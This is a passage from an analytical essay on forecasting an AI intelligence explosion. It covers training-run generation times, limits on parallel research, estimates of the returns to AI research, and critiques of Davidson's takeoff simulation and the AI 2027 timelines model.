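| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Davidson concludes that an intelligence explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months unless training runs have already become shorter or AI can improve a great deal without full retraining, for example through better tools or more efficient ways of running an existing model. The analysis convincingly answers the claim that retraining prevents acceleration, but it assumes that training runs can keep getting shorter. Forethought acknowledges that the delay from retraining could be much longer if developers cannot split a training run across enough chips.

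Some forecasts already imply more than one doubling of software efficiency in the time a training run takes. Chan and colleagues calculate that the first doubling takes 4.5 months and the third takes 2.6. If training runs take three months, developers could keep to that schedule only if each new model brought more than one doubling or much of the progress needed no retraining.

Hardware loops are even slower than software loops, and Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* ranks chip production as the slowest. A minimum time per generation is therefore a bigger problem for forecasts that also need hardware to improve quickly, such as Davidson and colleagues' simulation of a singularity within six years.

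### A ceiling on useful researchers

Trammell, who also co-wrote the 2023 review of growth models, starts instead from the exponent λ in the standard equation, which already reduces the benefit of extra researchers, but never to zero. At λ = 0.6, a million times as many researchers make progress about 4,000 times faster, so they do a year's work in about two hours. A billion times as many do it in about two minutes.

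Trammell finds this implausible and gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020) made a similar point about a possible crash programme to build human-level AI. Money speeds up research when teams can try several approaches at once and get quick results. It helps much less when they have to solve one problem before starting the next, or when a system has to learn in real time in the physical world.

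Trammell therefore adds a ceiling to the equation:

usable research effort = the smaller of (total research effort, ceiling)

The ceiling depends on what Trammell calls "parallelization technology", the tools for dividing up research, coordinating it and combining the results. An accurate simulator of the robot factory would raise the ceiling, because engineers could test many changes at once. Software that lets a team of AI agents work on one project raises the ceiling for AI research.

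AI research can only go so fast, partly because experiments have serial depth, meaning that some computations cannot begin until earlier ones have finished. With more chips, a company can run more experiments side by side, but it needs faster chips or some other technical advance to shorten each one. It also cannot skip the sequence by trying every possible model at once. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters could take only two values, light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross the storage required for all the combinations.

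The other reason is coordination. A million AI researchers are useful only if they pursue different ideas, learn from one another's results and fit their work together. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) modelled how many competing projects the US Air Force should fund and suggested running them in parallel during the early, cheaper stages of development. This helps when nobody knows which approach will work, but the chosen project still has to go through its later stages.

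Whether growth explodes in Trammell's model depends on how fast the ceiling rises. Suppose r is 1.2, and consider an advance that makes ideas so much harder to find that maintaining the same pace requires twice as much usable research. The same advance multiplies the number of AI workers by 2^1.2, or about 2.3. Trammell's three cases are then as follows:

- **The ceiling rises at least 2.3-fold.** It keeps up with the number of AI workers, so the standard result holds and growth explodes.
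- **The ceiling rises between 2-fold and 2.3-fold.** Growth still explodes, but more slowly. With the earlier values of λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5 and a first doubling that takes a year, the singularity comes after about 15 years without a ceiling. With a ceiling that limits research from the start and rises 2.1-fold, it takes more than 40.
- **The ceiling rises exactly 2-fold.** Progress is exponential. Automation may make it faster, but it does not keep accelerating.

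If the ceiling rises less than 2-fold, progress slows. An r below 1 still rules out a software explosion, so Trammell's ceiling adds a second condition. Past data provide little evidence about whether AI research would meet this second condition. Trammell thinks that a shortage of researchers has usually limited technology more than the difficulty of using them all at once, so estimates of r come mostly from a period when the ceiling did not matter.

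### Why research could still become extremely fast

Neither author concludes that automated research would be slow. Ord notes that if AI only made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a summary of a podcast interview recorded in July 2026, he thinks self-improvement probably won't cause an explosion but finds one credible. Even a temporary acceleration worries him. If five years of progress happened in one, society could miss seeing the weaker systems whose failures would have prompted regulation, and a developer with a one-year lead could end up many years ahead.

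Trammell still expects automated research to produce an explosion despite the ceiling, because AI researchers could become more intelligent as well as more numerous, and could get better at choosing experiments. Developers could also train them to think in different ways. At present, copies of one model share the same biases, which Trammell compares to having a hundred Einsteins when physics also needed a Bohr.

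AI systems may also be much easier to coordinate than people. A new copy can start with all its colleagues' knowledge and read all their code and experiment logs, whereas a new employee needs months of training. Trammell expects this to raise the ceiling sharply, but only once, when machines take over research. If the ceiling rose a thousandfold, ten doublings of the AI workforce would use up the increase. Better coordination also cannot shorten a long experiment, so serial depth is likely to be the more lasting limit.

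### How waiting time changes a forecast

Smooth takeoff models in effect set the generation time to zero, so a modeller has to change the models' structure to include it. The models account for duplicated work through λ, but they hold λ constant however large the workforce becomes. Trammell's ceiling replaces that constant with a limit that depends on technology.

A minimum generation time rules out a singularity but not explosive growth, since each round can still bring a larger percentage gain than the one before. It also doesn't limit how capable AI eventually becomes. Ord borrowed the term "generation time" from fields such as epidemiology, where it affects how fast a disease spreads but not how many people it eventually infects. In the earlier example, where each case infects 2.5 other people, new cases grow tenfold in about 13 days if a patient passes the disease on after five days,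 and in about 25 days if it takes ten. The final share infected is 89% either way.

The 1960 population equation also left out generation time. A pregnancy takes nine months regardless of population size, which rules out an infinite population, but fertility fell long before that limit could have mattered. Ord's theorem may likewise be correct about infinity but be of little help in predicting when AI progress will slow, if a shortage of chips or government action slows it first. The useful quantity for a forecaster is the shortest achievable generation time, because a minimum of one week would allow a far more extreme takeoff than a minimum of six months.

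AI companies already know how long their training runs take. Ord suggests that governments could require leading developers to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and the later stage in which models learn from tasks with checkable answers.

The limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once is harder to measure, because progress also slows when the easy ideas run out. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem for the same length of time. This would show at what point extra agents mostly duplicate one another's work, and whether better coordination tools move that point. The suggested problem is to train NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficiently. METR (2026) already uses the public records of a NanoGPT contest to compare AI agents' contributions with human progress over time.

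Agents can do this kind of work. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two AI coding agents spent two weeks on a version of the contest that counts training steps. They carried out about 10,000 runs and cut the number of steps from the human record of 2,990 to 2,930. Testing for a ceiling would require repeating the exercise with ten or a hundred times as many agents. Even then, we would learn more about coordination than about serial depth, because the average run used only about 1.4 hours of one chip's time, while the training runs that might limit a takeoff last for months.

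## Estimating the returns to AI research

Long training runs and crowded research teams matter less if the returns to AI research are too low for an explosion anyway. In the basic software loop, progress accelerates by itself only if r, the returns to research, exceeds 1. Published central estimates of r for AI software run from about 0.8 to 1.9, and most of their ranges include values above and below 1.

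### Inferring r from past progress

When progress is steady, r is the ratio of two growth rates:

r = (growth rate of software efficiency) / (growth rate of research effort)

In Jones's equation, technology eventually grows at λ/β times the rate of the research workforce. This ratio, r, is easiest to estimate by dividing the workforce's doubling time by the technology's. Anson Ho and colleagues studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation required for a given performance in pretraining halved every 8.4 months, so efficiency doubled in that time. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have doubled about every 9.7 months since late 2022. Dividing 9.7 by 8.4 gives an r of 1.15. The two figures cover different years, a common weakness of these estimates.

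The main obstacle to a high r is that ideas get harder to find. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", a 2020 paper by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, found that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors takes ever more research effort. Tadepalli explains that the same should be true of AI, because researchers can find each idea only once and have already used some of the easiest, such as removing duplicate text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data.

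Several groups have estimated r for particular kinds of software. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho used computer chess in *Estimating idea production* (2024). In a 2025 report for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared efficiency gains with the growth of research inputs in several fields. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, took their central value for r from computer vision. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, covered vision, reinforcement learning and language models.

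| Field | Estimate by | Central r | Range | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | progress of chess software |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | progress in computer vision |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | research inputs and efficiency gains |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | research inputs and efficiency gains |
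| Language models | Cunningham and colleagues | about 1 | – | efficiency and research inputs both tripling each year |
| Several fields | Eth and Davidson | – | 1–4 | efficiency doubling times and growth of inputs |
| Mostly language models | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | four measures of efficiency, staff of leading companies |

The rows are not fully independent. Davidson and Houlden say that their paper draws heavily on 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues, as does Eth and Davidson's. Ho and Whitfill describe the available measures of research inputs and outputs as very imperfect. Language models are the most relevant field and have the highest central estimate, but their history is short.

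With λ = 0.6 and a first doubling of 4.5 months, as in Chan and colleagues' calculation, the solution to the simple equation becomes infinite after about 14 years if r is 1.07, 4.5 years if r is 1.26, and about two years if r is 1.89. If r is 0.83, the value for chess, it never does. The published estimates therefore don't settle whether growth explodes or when.

### How the choice of data changes r

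Much of the disagreement arises because researchers count different things as efficiency. In the next table, research effort always grows 2.4-fold a year, which is Tadepalli's figure for staff at leading companies. The efficiency measures come from studies listed by Tadepalli and by Cunningham and colleagues.

| Measure of efficiency | Yearly gain | Resulting r |
|---|---|---|
| Computation for pretraining a language model | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
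| Cost of running a language model on graduate-level science questions, excluding cheaper hardware | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
| Computation for image recognition | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Everything that improves language models, low estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.5 |
| Everything that improves language models, high estimate | 10-fold | 2.7 |
| Only those improvements that help language models of any size equally | 1.1-fold | 0.1 |

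The estimate of r depends just as much on how research effort is measured. If efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year, measuring effort by staff at leading companies gives an r of 1.07. Using research and engineering staff across the whole sector, which grows by only about 23% a year, would raise r to 4.4. Counting compute for experiments as well as staff at leading companies makes research effort grow about 3.2-fold a year and lowers r to 0.8. This last measure makes sense if experiments limit progress.

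The bottom row of the table poses the biggest problem for predictions of a software explosion. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations. They could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but a factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training, leaving a factor of only 2.6 from changes that help at any scale.

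A software explosion would have to happen with a fixed stock of chips, so these scale-dependent gains might not continue. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

If training compute T is 100, raising software efficiency A from 10 to 100 makes the model ten times as capable. Raising A further doesn't make it more capable until the developer gets more chips.

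Cunningham and colleagues also offer a less pessimistic explanation. Developers expected ever larger training runs, so they looked for algorithms that would suit such runs. With a fixed stock of chips, they might have looked for other algorithms and found them. This is hard to test with past data because training compute grew throughout the period.

### Efficiency and capability as separate conditions

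The simple equation treats a large enough number of weak researchers as equal to a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli's model therefore follows two quantities. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work a unit of compute does on those tasks. (If AI gets better at a task it can already do, that counts as efficiency.) Each has its own returns:

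r_E = (growth rate of efficiency) / (growth rate of research effort)

r_C = (rate at which the human share of tasks shrinks) / ((1−σ) × growth rate of research effort)

As before, σ measures how easily one task can replace another. A software explosion requires both r_E and r_C to exceed 1. If only efficiency improves fast enough, the tasks that people still do limit progress. If only capability improves fast enough, the AI workforce spreads over more tasks but doesn't grow fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

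In this model, AI never takes over every research task, but progress can still explode if the share of tasks left to humans shrinks quickly enough. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues reached a similar result about bottlenecks.

Nobody has published a complete list of AI research tasks and which of them AI can do, so Tadepalli infers the automated share from METR's time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that an AI system completes half the time. The conversion has four steps:

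1. Assume that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer.
2. Estimate how much working time goes into tasks of each length. In METR's test suite, the share of hours in tasks above a given length falls by about 60% each time that length doubles, at least beyond four hours. Each doubling of the horizon therefore automates 60% of the remaining human work.
3. Measure how fast the horizon grows. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023.
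4. Keep only the part due to software. One study attributes 46% of the growth to better algorithms and the rest to more training compute.

With these figures, software progress alone removes about 69% of the remaining human work in AI research each year. At σ = 0.61, this gives a capability return of 3.45.

That rate of automation is far higher than Jones and Tonetti's estimates of 1.7% a year for American business and about 4% for computer manufacturing. AI research may be easier to automate than either, but METR's tasks are scored automatically, have a clear scope and need little outside context, which may make them easier to automate than real research. The 60% figure also rests on only 15 tasks longer than four hours, none above 18.5 hours. If Tadepalli had fitted the data from one hour upwards, each doubling of the horizon would have automated only about 30% of the remaining work, and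 the capability return would have been about 1.4.

Evidence from inside AI companies also suggests caution. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the futurist Ramez Naam compares projections based on benchmarks with the tasks that AI completes at OpenAI and Google. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the projected length is 33 times the length observed at OpenAI and 41 times the length observed at Google.

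A constant gap of this kind would not affect Tadepalli's result, because the formula uses only the horizon's growth rate. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, at least at OpenAI. With Tadepalli's other inputs unchanged, the capability return would fall below 1 if the real horizon took more than about 15 months to double.

To estimate efficiency gains, Tadepalli gives half the weight to the cost of running language models and a sixth each to pretraining, image recognition and the improvements that help at any scale. The weighted average is a 2.5-fold gain a year, which gives an efficiency return of 1.07. A reduction of about 6% would bring it down to the threshold.

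### Why 49% is not a probability

Tadepalli then drew the six inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges based on the published evidence. The efficiency return exceeded 1 in 56% of the draws and the capability return in 85%. Both exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws, and the model produced an explosion in those cases. In another 37%, a low efficiency return alone prevented one.

The rate of efficiency progress is the largest source of this uncertainty. Knowing it exactly would remove 45% of the variation in whether an explosion occurs, while knowing the other five inputs together would remove 24%. The remaining 31% depends on how the inputs combine. An explosion occurred in none of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

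The 49% is the share of draws from ranges that Tadepalli chose, and Tadepalli warns that it is not the probability of an explosion. Other reasonable choices give quite different shares. If the efficiency estimate came only from the cost of running models, with the same spread as before, the efficiency return would exceed 1 in about three quarters of draws instead of 56%. If research effort also included compute for experiments, the return would exceed 1 in only about 30%.

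The draws also assume that the model is right. The model leaves out the need for compute to run experiments, which could make an explosion less likely. It also counts AI that chooses research directions far better than any person only as a gain in efficiency, though such AI could make an explosion more likely. Varying the inputs cannot show how much either omission matters.

The result is more useful for deciding what to measure. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of draws, so better data on efficiency would help most. Even this ranking depends on the conversion from time horizons, because a much slower rate of automation would make capability the tighter limit.

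### Whether the present loop is strong enough

Estimates of r describe a loop in which AI does all the research. The loop is weaker while people still do much of the research, so progress might not yet sustain its own acceleration even if r is above 1. Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, argues that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

Naam cites the model by Cunningham and colleagues, in which acceleration sustains itself if

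r × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. If r is 1, those 4.5 points must double research effort, so each point must raise it by roughly 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues then estimated the actual effect. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain. Even if research effort had quadrupled, it would have grown by only about 9% per point, and the loop would have a little over half the strength it needs. Cunningham and colleagues think the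 fourfold figure is very likely too high.

Naam's shortfall is larger, and in the same model it would mean those 16 points had raised total research effort by only about 30% to 65%. This is plausible, because faster coding does not speed up every part of research, and staff are only one of the research inputs. The 5-to-10-fold figure therefore depends heavily on how much AI helps researchers, which surveys measure poorly.

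According to Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Naam also argues that AI automates only short pieces of research, that further gains need exponentially more money and compute, and that the pace of AI progress had shown no sign of increasing. Smith also cites the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that AI progress has accelerated but that each further unit of progress costs more. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

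The main reply is that the loop may soon be much stronger. Cunningham and colleagues expect the benefit per index point to keep rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The average over the past 16 points could therefore be a poor guide to the next 16. The two METR researchers who helped write the paper call its calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

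Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. As Smith reports, Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics because AI can practise on problems with checkable answers. In such fields, AI has gone from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years. This is a good reason to expect sudden gains on quick, well-defined experiments, but it is less convincing for ideas that researchers can only check with a long and expensive training run.

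### Measurements from inside AI companies

In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, after three months of work inside the company. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range as about 1.3 to 3 times. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On those figures, progress would have sped up by about 20% without AI's help.

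This is the strongest evidence against Naam's claim that nothing had accelerated, but outsiders cannot check much of it. The assessment uses Anthropic's own capability index. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) points out that Anthropic commissioned the assessment shortly before selling shares to the public and redacted the evidence that METR found most useful.

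A doubled pace alone is also weak evidence about r, because if software efficiency and research effort both start growing twice as fast, their ratio stays the same. Research effort probably did grow faster. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute running coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months. An estimate of r that counted only human staff would wrongly include the agents' contribution in the returns to research.

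METR's finding may even be compatible with a loop that is still too weak to sustain itself. If AI raised the pace of progress from 1.2 to 2 times the old pace, progress became about 1.7 times as fast. Spread over 16 index points, this is about 3% per point if speed rises in proportion to effort, or 7% if λ is 0.5, both well below 15%. The calculation is rough because Anthropic's index differs from the public one, but it shows that AI can speed up research a lot before the acceleration sustains itself.

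An acceleration can also be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts" that occur when AI improves only some parts of model development. Suppose two processes each use half of the compute in training, and AI reduces one of them to almost no compute. Efficiency roughly doubles, then stops rising until someone improves the other process. Mowshowitz concludes from METR's report that no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns are visible yet. That is encouraging for those who predict an explosion, but a year of faster progress could look the same at the start of a growth spurt.

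OpenAI's data measure automation more directly. Smith reports that Theo Jaffee interprets them as showing that AI cannot yet fully automate even the smaller research tasks. Naam also uses OpenAI's data, from June to October, and finds a widening gap between benchmarks and real work.

These data concern capability, so they can test Tadepalli's second condition but not the first. Naam's comparison is crude, because it covers only a few months and researchers may have handed over harder tasks as the agents improved. Still, it suggests that benchmarks could make the second condition look easier to meet than it is.

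If a company's progress did not accelerate, researchers could not infer r from that either. The standard equation predicts steady progress when research effort grows steadily, whether r is 0.8 or 1.8.

Developers' own tests of AI research skill have had mixed results. Cunningham and colleagues conclude from the published reports on Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 that AI models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but often fail at complex debugging. Anthropic also compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

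Results like these indicate which parts of research AI can take over, but they don't measure how much harder the next idea will be to find, which r depends on.

### What would narrow the range

Takeoff models already include r, so a critic who thinks it is too high can enter a lower value. It is harder to allow for changes in r as AI takes over more of the research. Most models hold r constant, and the usual method of estimating it, from a ratio of growth rates, is reliable only while progress is steady. If AI is now changing the pace of research, this method is becoming less reliable just as forecasters need it most. Cunningham and colleagues list measuring returns outside steady growth as future work.

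AI companies could provide much better data without revealing their methods. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, what share of technical advances AI produces, and how they divide research spending between staff, data, experiments and running AI workers. No public data exist on the share spent on running AI workers. To measure how fast its algorithms are improving, a company could record each year how much computation it needs to match one fixed older model on the same tests. Repeating the comparison with small and large training runs would show which gains depend on scale.

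## Equations and parameters chosen by judgement

Past data leave r uncertain, and there are hardly any data for some other inputs to takeoff models. Modellers then pick a convenient equation and fill in numbers that seem reasonable. The critics of econophysics had similar worries about models based more on familiar mathematics than on evidence about the economy. Two AI forecasts show how much results can depend on such choices: Davidson's 2023 simulation and the timelines model behind *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025.

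### The difficulty curve in Davidson's simulation

Davidson guessed how much effective compute AI would need to automate 20% of cognitive tasks and how much it would need to automate all of them. The simulation also needs figures for other shares, such as the 6% at which investors "wake up", so the code divides the gap between the 20% and 100% requirements, in orders of magnitude, into seven equal steps. It sets the requirement for 50% four steps below the requirement for 100%, the requirement for 10% eight and a half steps below it, and the requirement for 5% nine and a half steps below it.

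A critic who read the code noticed that if new evidence suggests full automation is 1,000 times harder than Davidson thought, while the estimate for 20% automation stays the same, the easiest tasks oddly become easier in the model. This happens because all the steps get longer, including those below 20%.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Operations needed, Davidson's best guess | Operations needed if full automation is 1,000 times harder |
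|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10^30.6 | 10^29.5 |
| 10% | 10^31.1 | 10^30.5 |
| 20% | 10^32 | 10^32 |
| 50% | 10^33.7 | 10^35 |
| 100% | 10^36 | 10^39 |

Investors then wake up about two and a half years sooner, only because of the rule. The critic rewrote the code so that requirements below 20% no longer depended on the top requirement. With this change, the wake-up date stayed the same and takeoff lasted 11 years instead of 8.6.

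Davidson's defence was that if tasks above 20% are close together in difficulty, tasks below 20% probably are too. That is a reasonable guess, but according to the report, the range from 1% to 20% is probably at least as wide as the range from 20% to 100%. With the best-guess inputs, the code makes it at most about half as wide.

The critic also disputed one of Davidson's main conclusions, that a slower takeoff means earlier full automation if the difficulty of full automation is fixed. In the simulation, widening the gap between the 20% milestone and a fixed requirement for full automation makes the milestone easier to reach, so AI starts helping with research sooner. But whatever makes takeoff slow might also make it harder for AI to replace people in research. When the critic widened the gap, lowered ρ for research from −0.5 to −1.25 and removed the option of saving training compute by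 running models for longer, full automation came later. Davidson's conclusion therefore holds only if the inputs can vary independently, which the report did not show.

### Reviewers who wanted a different equation

An invited reviewer compared the project to forecasting the industrial revolution in 1750 and warned in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* that some assumed equations could be "completely off". The reviewer objected, for example, that multiplying hardware by software efficiency to get effective compute assumes a better algorithm gives the same proportional gain at any scale.

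The reviewer cited data on the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to transformers, the design behind today's language models. Transformers' advantage grew with the size of the training run. If it kept growing at the same rate from 10^24 to 10^36 operations, simple multiplication would understate the advantage about 150-fold. Three such advances would raise the error to several million-fold, and full automation would arrive much sooner. With a fixed stock of chips, though, the same pattern works against a software explosion, as the previous section explained.

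The reviewer thought Davidson had probably underestimated the gap between the easiest and hardest paid work. Some of the evidence concerned variation within one field, such as the range from weak to strong Go players, but the gap depends mostly on differences between fields. Several of Davidson's figures were also lower bounds, so the largest was more relevant than their average. The reviewer expected a faster takeoff than Davidson if some new technique made the model irrelevant, but a slower one if the model was roughly right.

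Sensitivity tests did not settle such questions. Davidson varied one input at a time and kept the others at their default values. The reviewer pointed out that an input that matters little at those defaults may matter a lot when the other inputs have different values, and asked for tests that varied several inputs at once.

### Five arguments for later dates

Trent Kannegieter presented Davidson with a long review of the simulation. He did not dispute the feedback loop but gave five reasons to expect later dates. One concerned λ, the exponent that accounts for duplicated research, which the simulation's website calls the parallelisation penalty. Davidson set it at 0.7, so ten times as much research makes progress five times as fast. Kannegieter cited estimates for machine learning of 0.02 to 0.13. At 0.1, ten times as much research makes progress only 26% faster.

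With Davidson's best guesses, lowering λ from 0.7 to 0.1 delayed full automation from 2040 to 2045. Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, tried settings that gave earlier dates and found a delay of only two or three years. The delays are small for such a large change, probably because larger spending on chips continues to drive progress. In the basic software loop, however, the same change would divide r by seven if β stayed the same. None of the published central estimates of r would then remain above 1, the level it must exceed for software alone to cause an explosion.

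Kannegieter's other arguments were about things the simulation left out or treated too optimistically:

- Good training data could run short as AI-generated text fills the web and publishers restrict access.
- Models of the 2020 type might never reason abstractly enough for safety-critical work, however much compute they had.
- Automation might raise GDP less than Davidson assumed, leaving less money for research. Firms may adopt AI that does a worse job than people but costs less, and displaced workers may not find equally productive jobs.
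- A Chinese invasion of Taiwan could set back the most advanced chips by about 20 months.

Davidson thought the review made many good points. The exchange also produced several replies: AI-generated data could ease a shortage, investors could put a larger share of GDP into AI even if GDP grew slowly, and new talent could offset some of the duplicated work. The argument about abstract reasoning has held up least well. Its evidence included AI's failures at long multiplication and visual puzzles, and AI has since become better at mathematics than almost everyone.

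Updating the inputs has so far moved the forecast earlier, because compute and algorithms both improved faster than Davidson expected. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), newer data moves the simulation's median from 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Some of the factors Kannegieter says were omitted may still cause delays, but correcting only for them in 2023 would have made the forecast worse.

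### The curve behind AI 2027

*AI 2027* describes, month by month, how AI might take over AI research and become superintelligent in 2027. One of its authors says in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team considered 2027 close to the most likely year for this. Their median dates were later.

The authors supported the scenario with a model of when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI company's coding much faster and more cheaply than its best engineers. Their simpler method extrapolated METR's time horizon, at a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. They started it at 15 minutes in 2025, with a first doubling time of 4.5 months. About 40% of the probability went to an exponential curve, on which the doubling time stays the same. Another 40% or so went to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. After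 t months, the horizon on that curve is

H = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.6)

The doubling times add up to 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, at which point the horizon becomes infinite.

The best-known critique is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* by titotal (2025), a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym. In it, titotal points out that the curve reaches infinity on the same date whatever the starting horizon. Going from 15 minutes to about a month and a half of work takes ten doublings, or 29 months. Starting from 15 nanoseconds, a horizon 60 billion times shorter, would add 36 doublings but only about 15 months, for a total of less than 45 months.

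A Reddit user set the start to 15 nanoseconds in the full simulation, where some runs use the exponential curve. The median date for a superhuman coder was 2035, but the most common date was still mid-2026. The starting data therefore mattered in the exponential runs but hardly at all in the superexponential ones.

The authors had reasons to expect shrinking doubling times. Someone who can complete a week-long project may need few new skills for a year-long one, and an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length would arguably have an infinite horizon. titotal doubted the first reason, because AI has far fewer examples of long projects to learn from. Even if both reasons are sound, they don't imply that each doubling should take 10% less time than the one before. The authors later agreed that the choice of function was fairly arbitrary.

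METR's data also could not determine which curve to use. titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to the 11 available points, and they matched about equally well. One predicted an infinite time horizon by 2030, and the other a horizon of a few months. Six curves of this general kind predicted that the superhuman coder would arrive in anywhere from less than a year to ten years, or never. Ord's growth functions have the same problem.

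The authors preferred a second, more complicated method. Its write-up included a curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters had estimated themselves instead of the fitted curve. A graph the authors shared to compare new AI models with their forecast did not come from the simulation either. Readers could easily have mistaken the curve and the graph for evidence that the data supported the forecast.

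Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, promised to correct the graph and clarify the RE-Bench estimates, and dropped one argument for the superexponential curve. They still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility and put the chance above 10% even without that curve. They also defended estimating important unmeasured factors, because a forecast without them would be incomplete.

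*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argues that titotal sometimes demands too close a match with past data. This is a fair reply to some complaints about fit, since the data are few and noisy. But it does not answer the 15-nanosecond test, which shows a flaw in the curve itself.

### Why the date moved by five years

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model extrapolates METR's time horizon to estimate the effective compute needed to automate all coding at an AI company. It then tracks "research taste", the ability to choose and interpret experiments, until AI matches the best human researcher and eventually becomes superintelligent. The project acknowledges that only some inputs come from data and calls the rest "intuitive guesses".

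With median inputs, the superhuman coder now arrived in December 2031, about five years later than on the old superexponential curve. The AI Futures Project broke down the difference:

| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| New inputs, mainly for the time horizon | about 1 year |
| Less help from AI before it can do all the coding | about 2 years |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | about 1 year |
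| Compute for experiments included | about 1 year |

The second row includes a bug that had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research in the meantime. It also includes diminishing returns, because the old model had implicitly assumed that ideas would not get harder to find. Growth economists had included diminishing returns in their models for decades, and Davidson's 2023 simulation had both diminishing returns and compute for experiments. The common complaint that outsiders had missed a mechanism was therefore correct here, and the missing mechanisms changed the forecast by years. The modellers say that better modelling changed their views more than new evidence did.

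The revision also changed whether progress accelerated by itself. In the old model, once AI did all the research, each doubling of research speed took about 70% as long as the last. In the new model, with median inputs and improvement only in research taste, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. Successive doublings still get faster in 38% of the simulations.

The shape of the time-horizon curve remains a matter of judgement. With Kokotajlo's inputs, an exponential curve delays the predicted date of full automation of coding by five years, to 2034. If the horizon doubles about every four months, as it did in the most recent data, even the exponential curve gives 2030.

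### Forecasts and measurements in 2026

The forecasts soon moved earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. One reason, based mostly on measurements, was that the time horizon was doubling faster than they had estimated. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon required for full automation from three years to one, a judgement he made after being impressed by one model, Claude Opus 4.6.

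By mid-2026, the AI Futures Project thought time horizons had "huge weaknesses" as a guide, partly because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to full automation. It added two forecasts, one based on company revenue and the other on coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI. In the simplest version of the uplift forecast, uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the level needed at 20 and the doubling time at five months. Uplift minus 1 would then take about 21 months to grow from 1 to 19.

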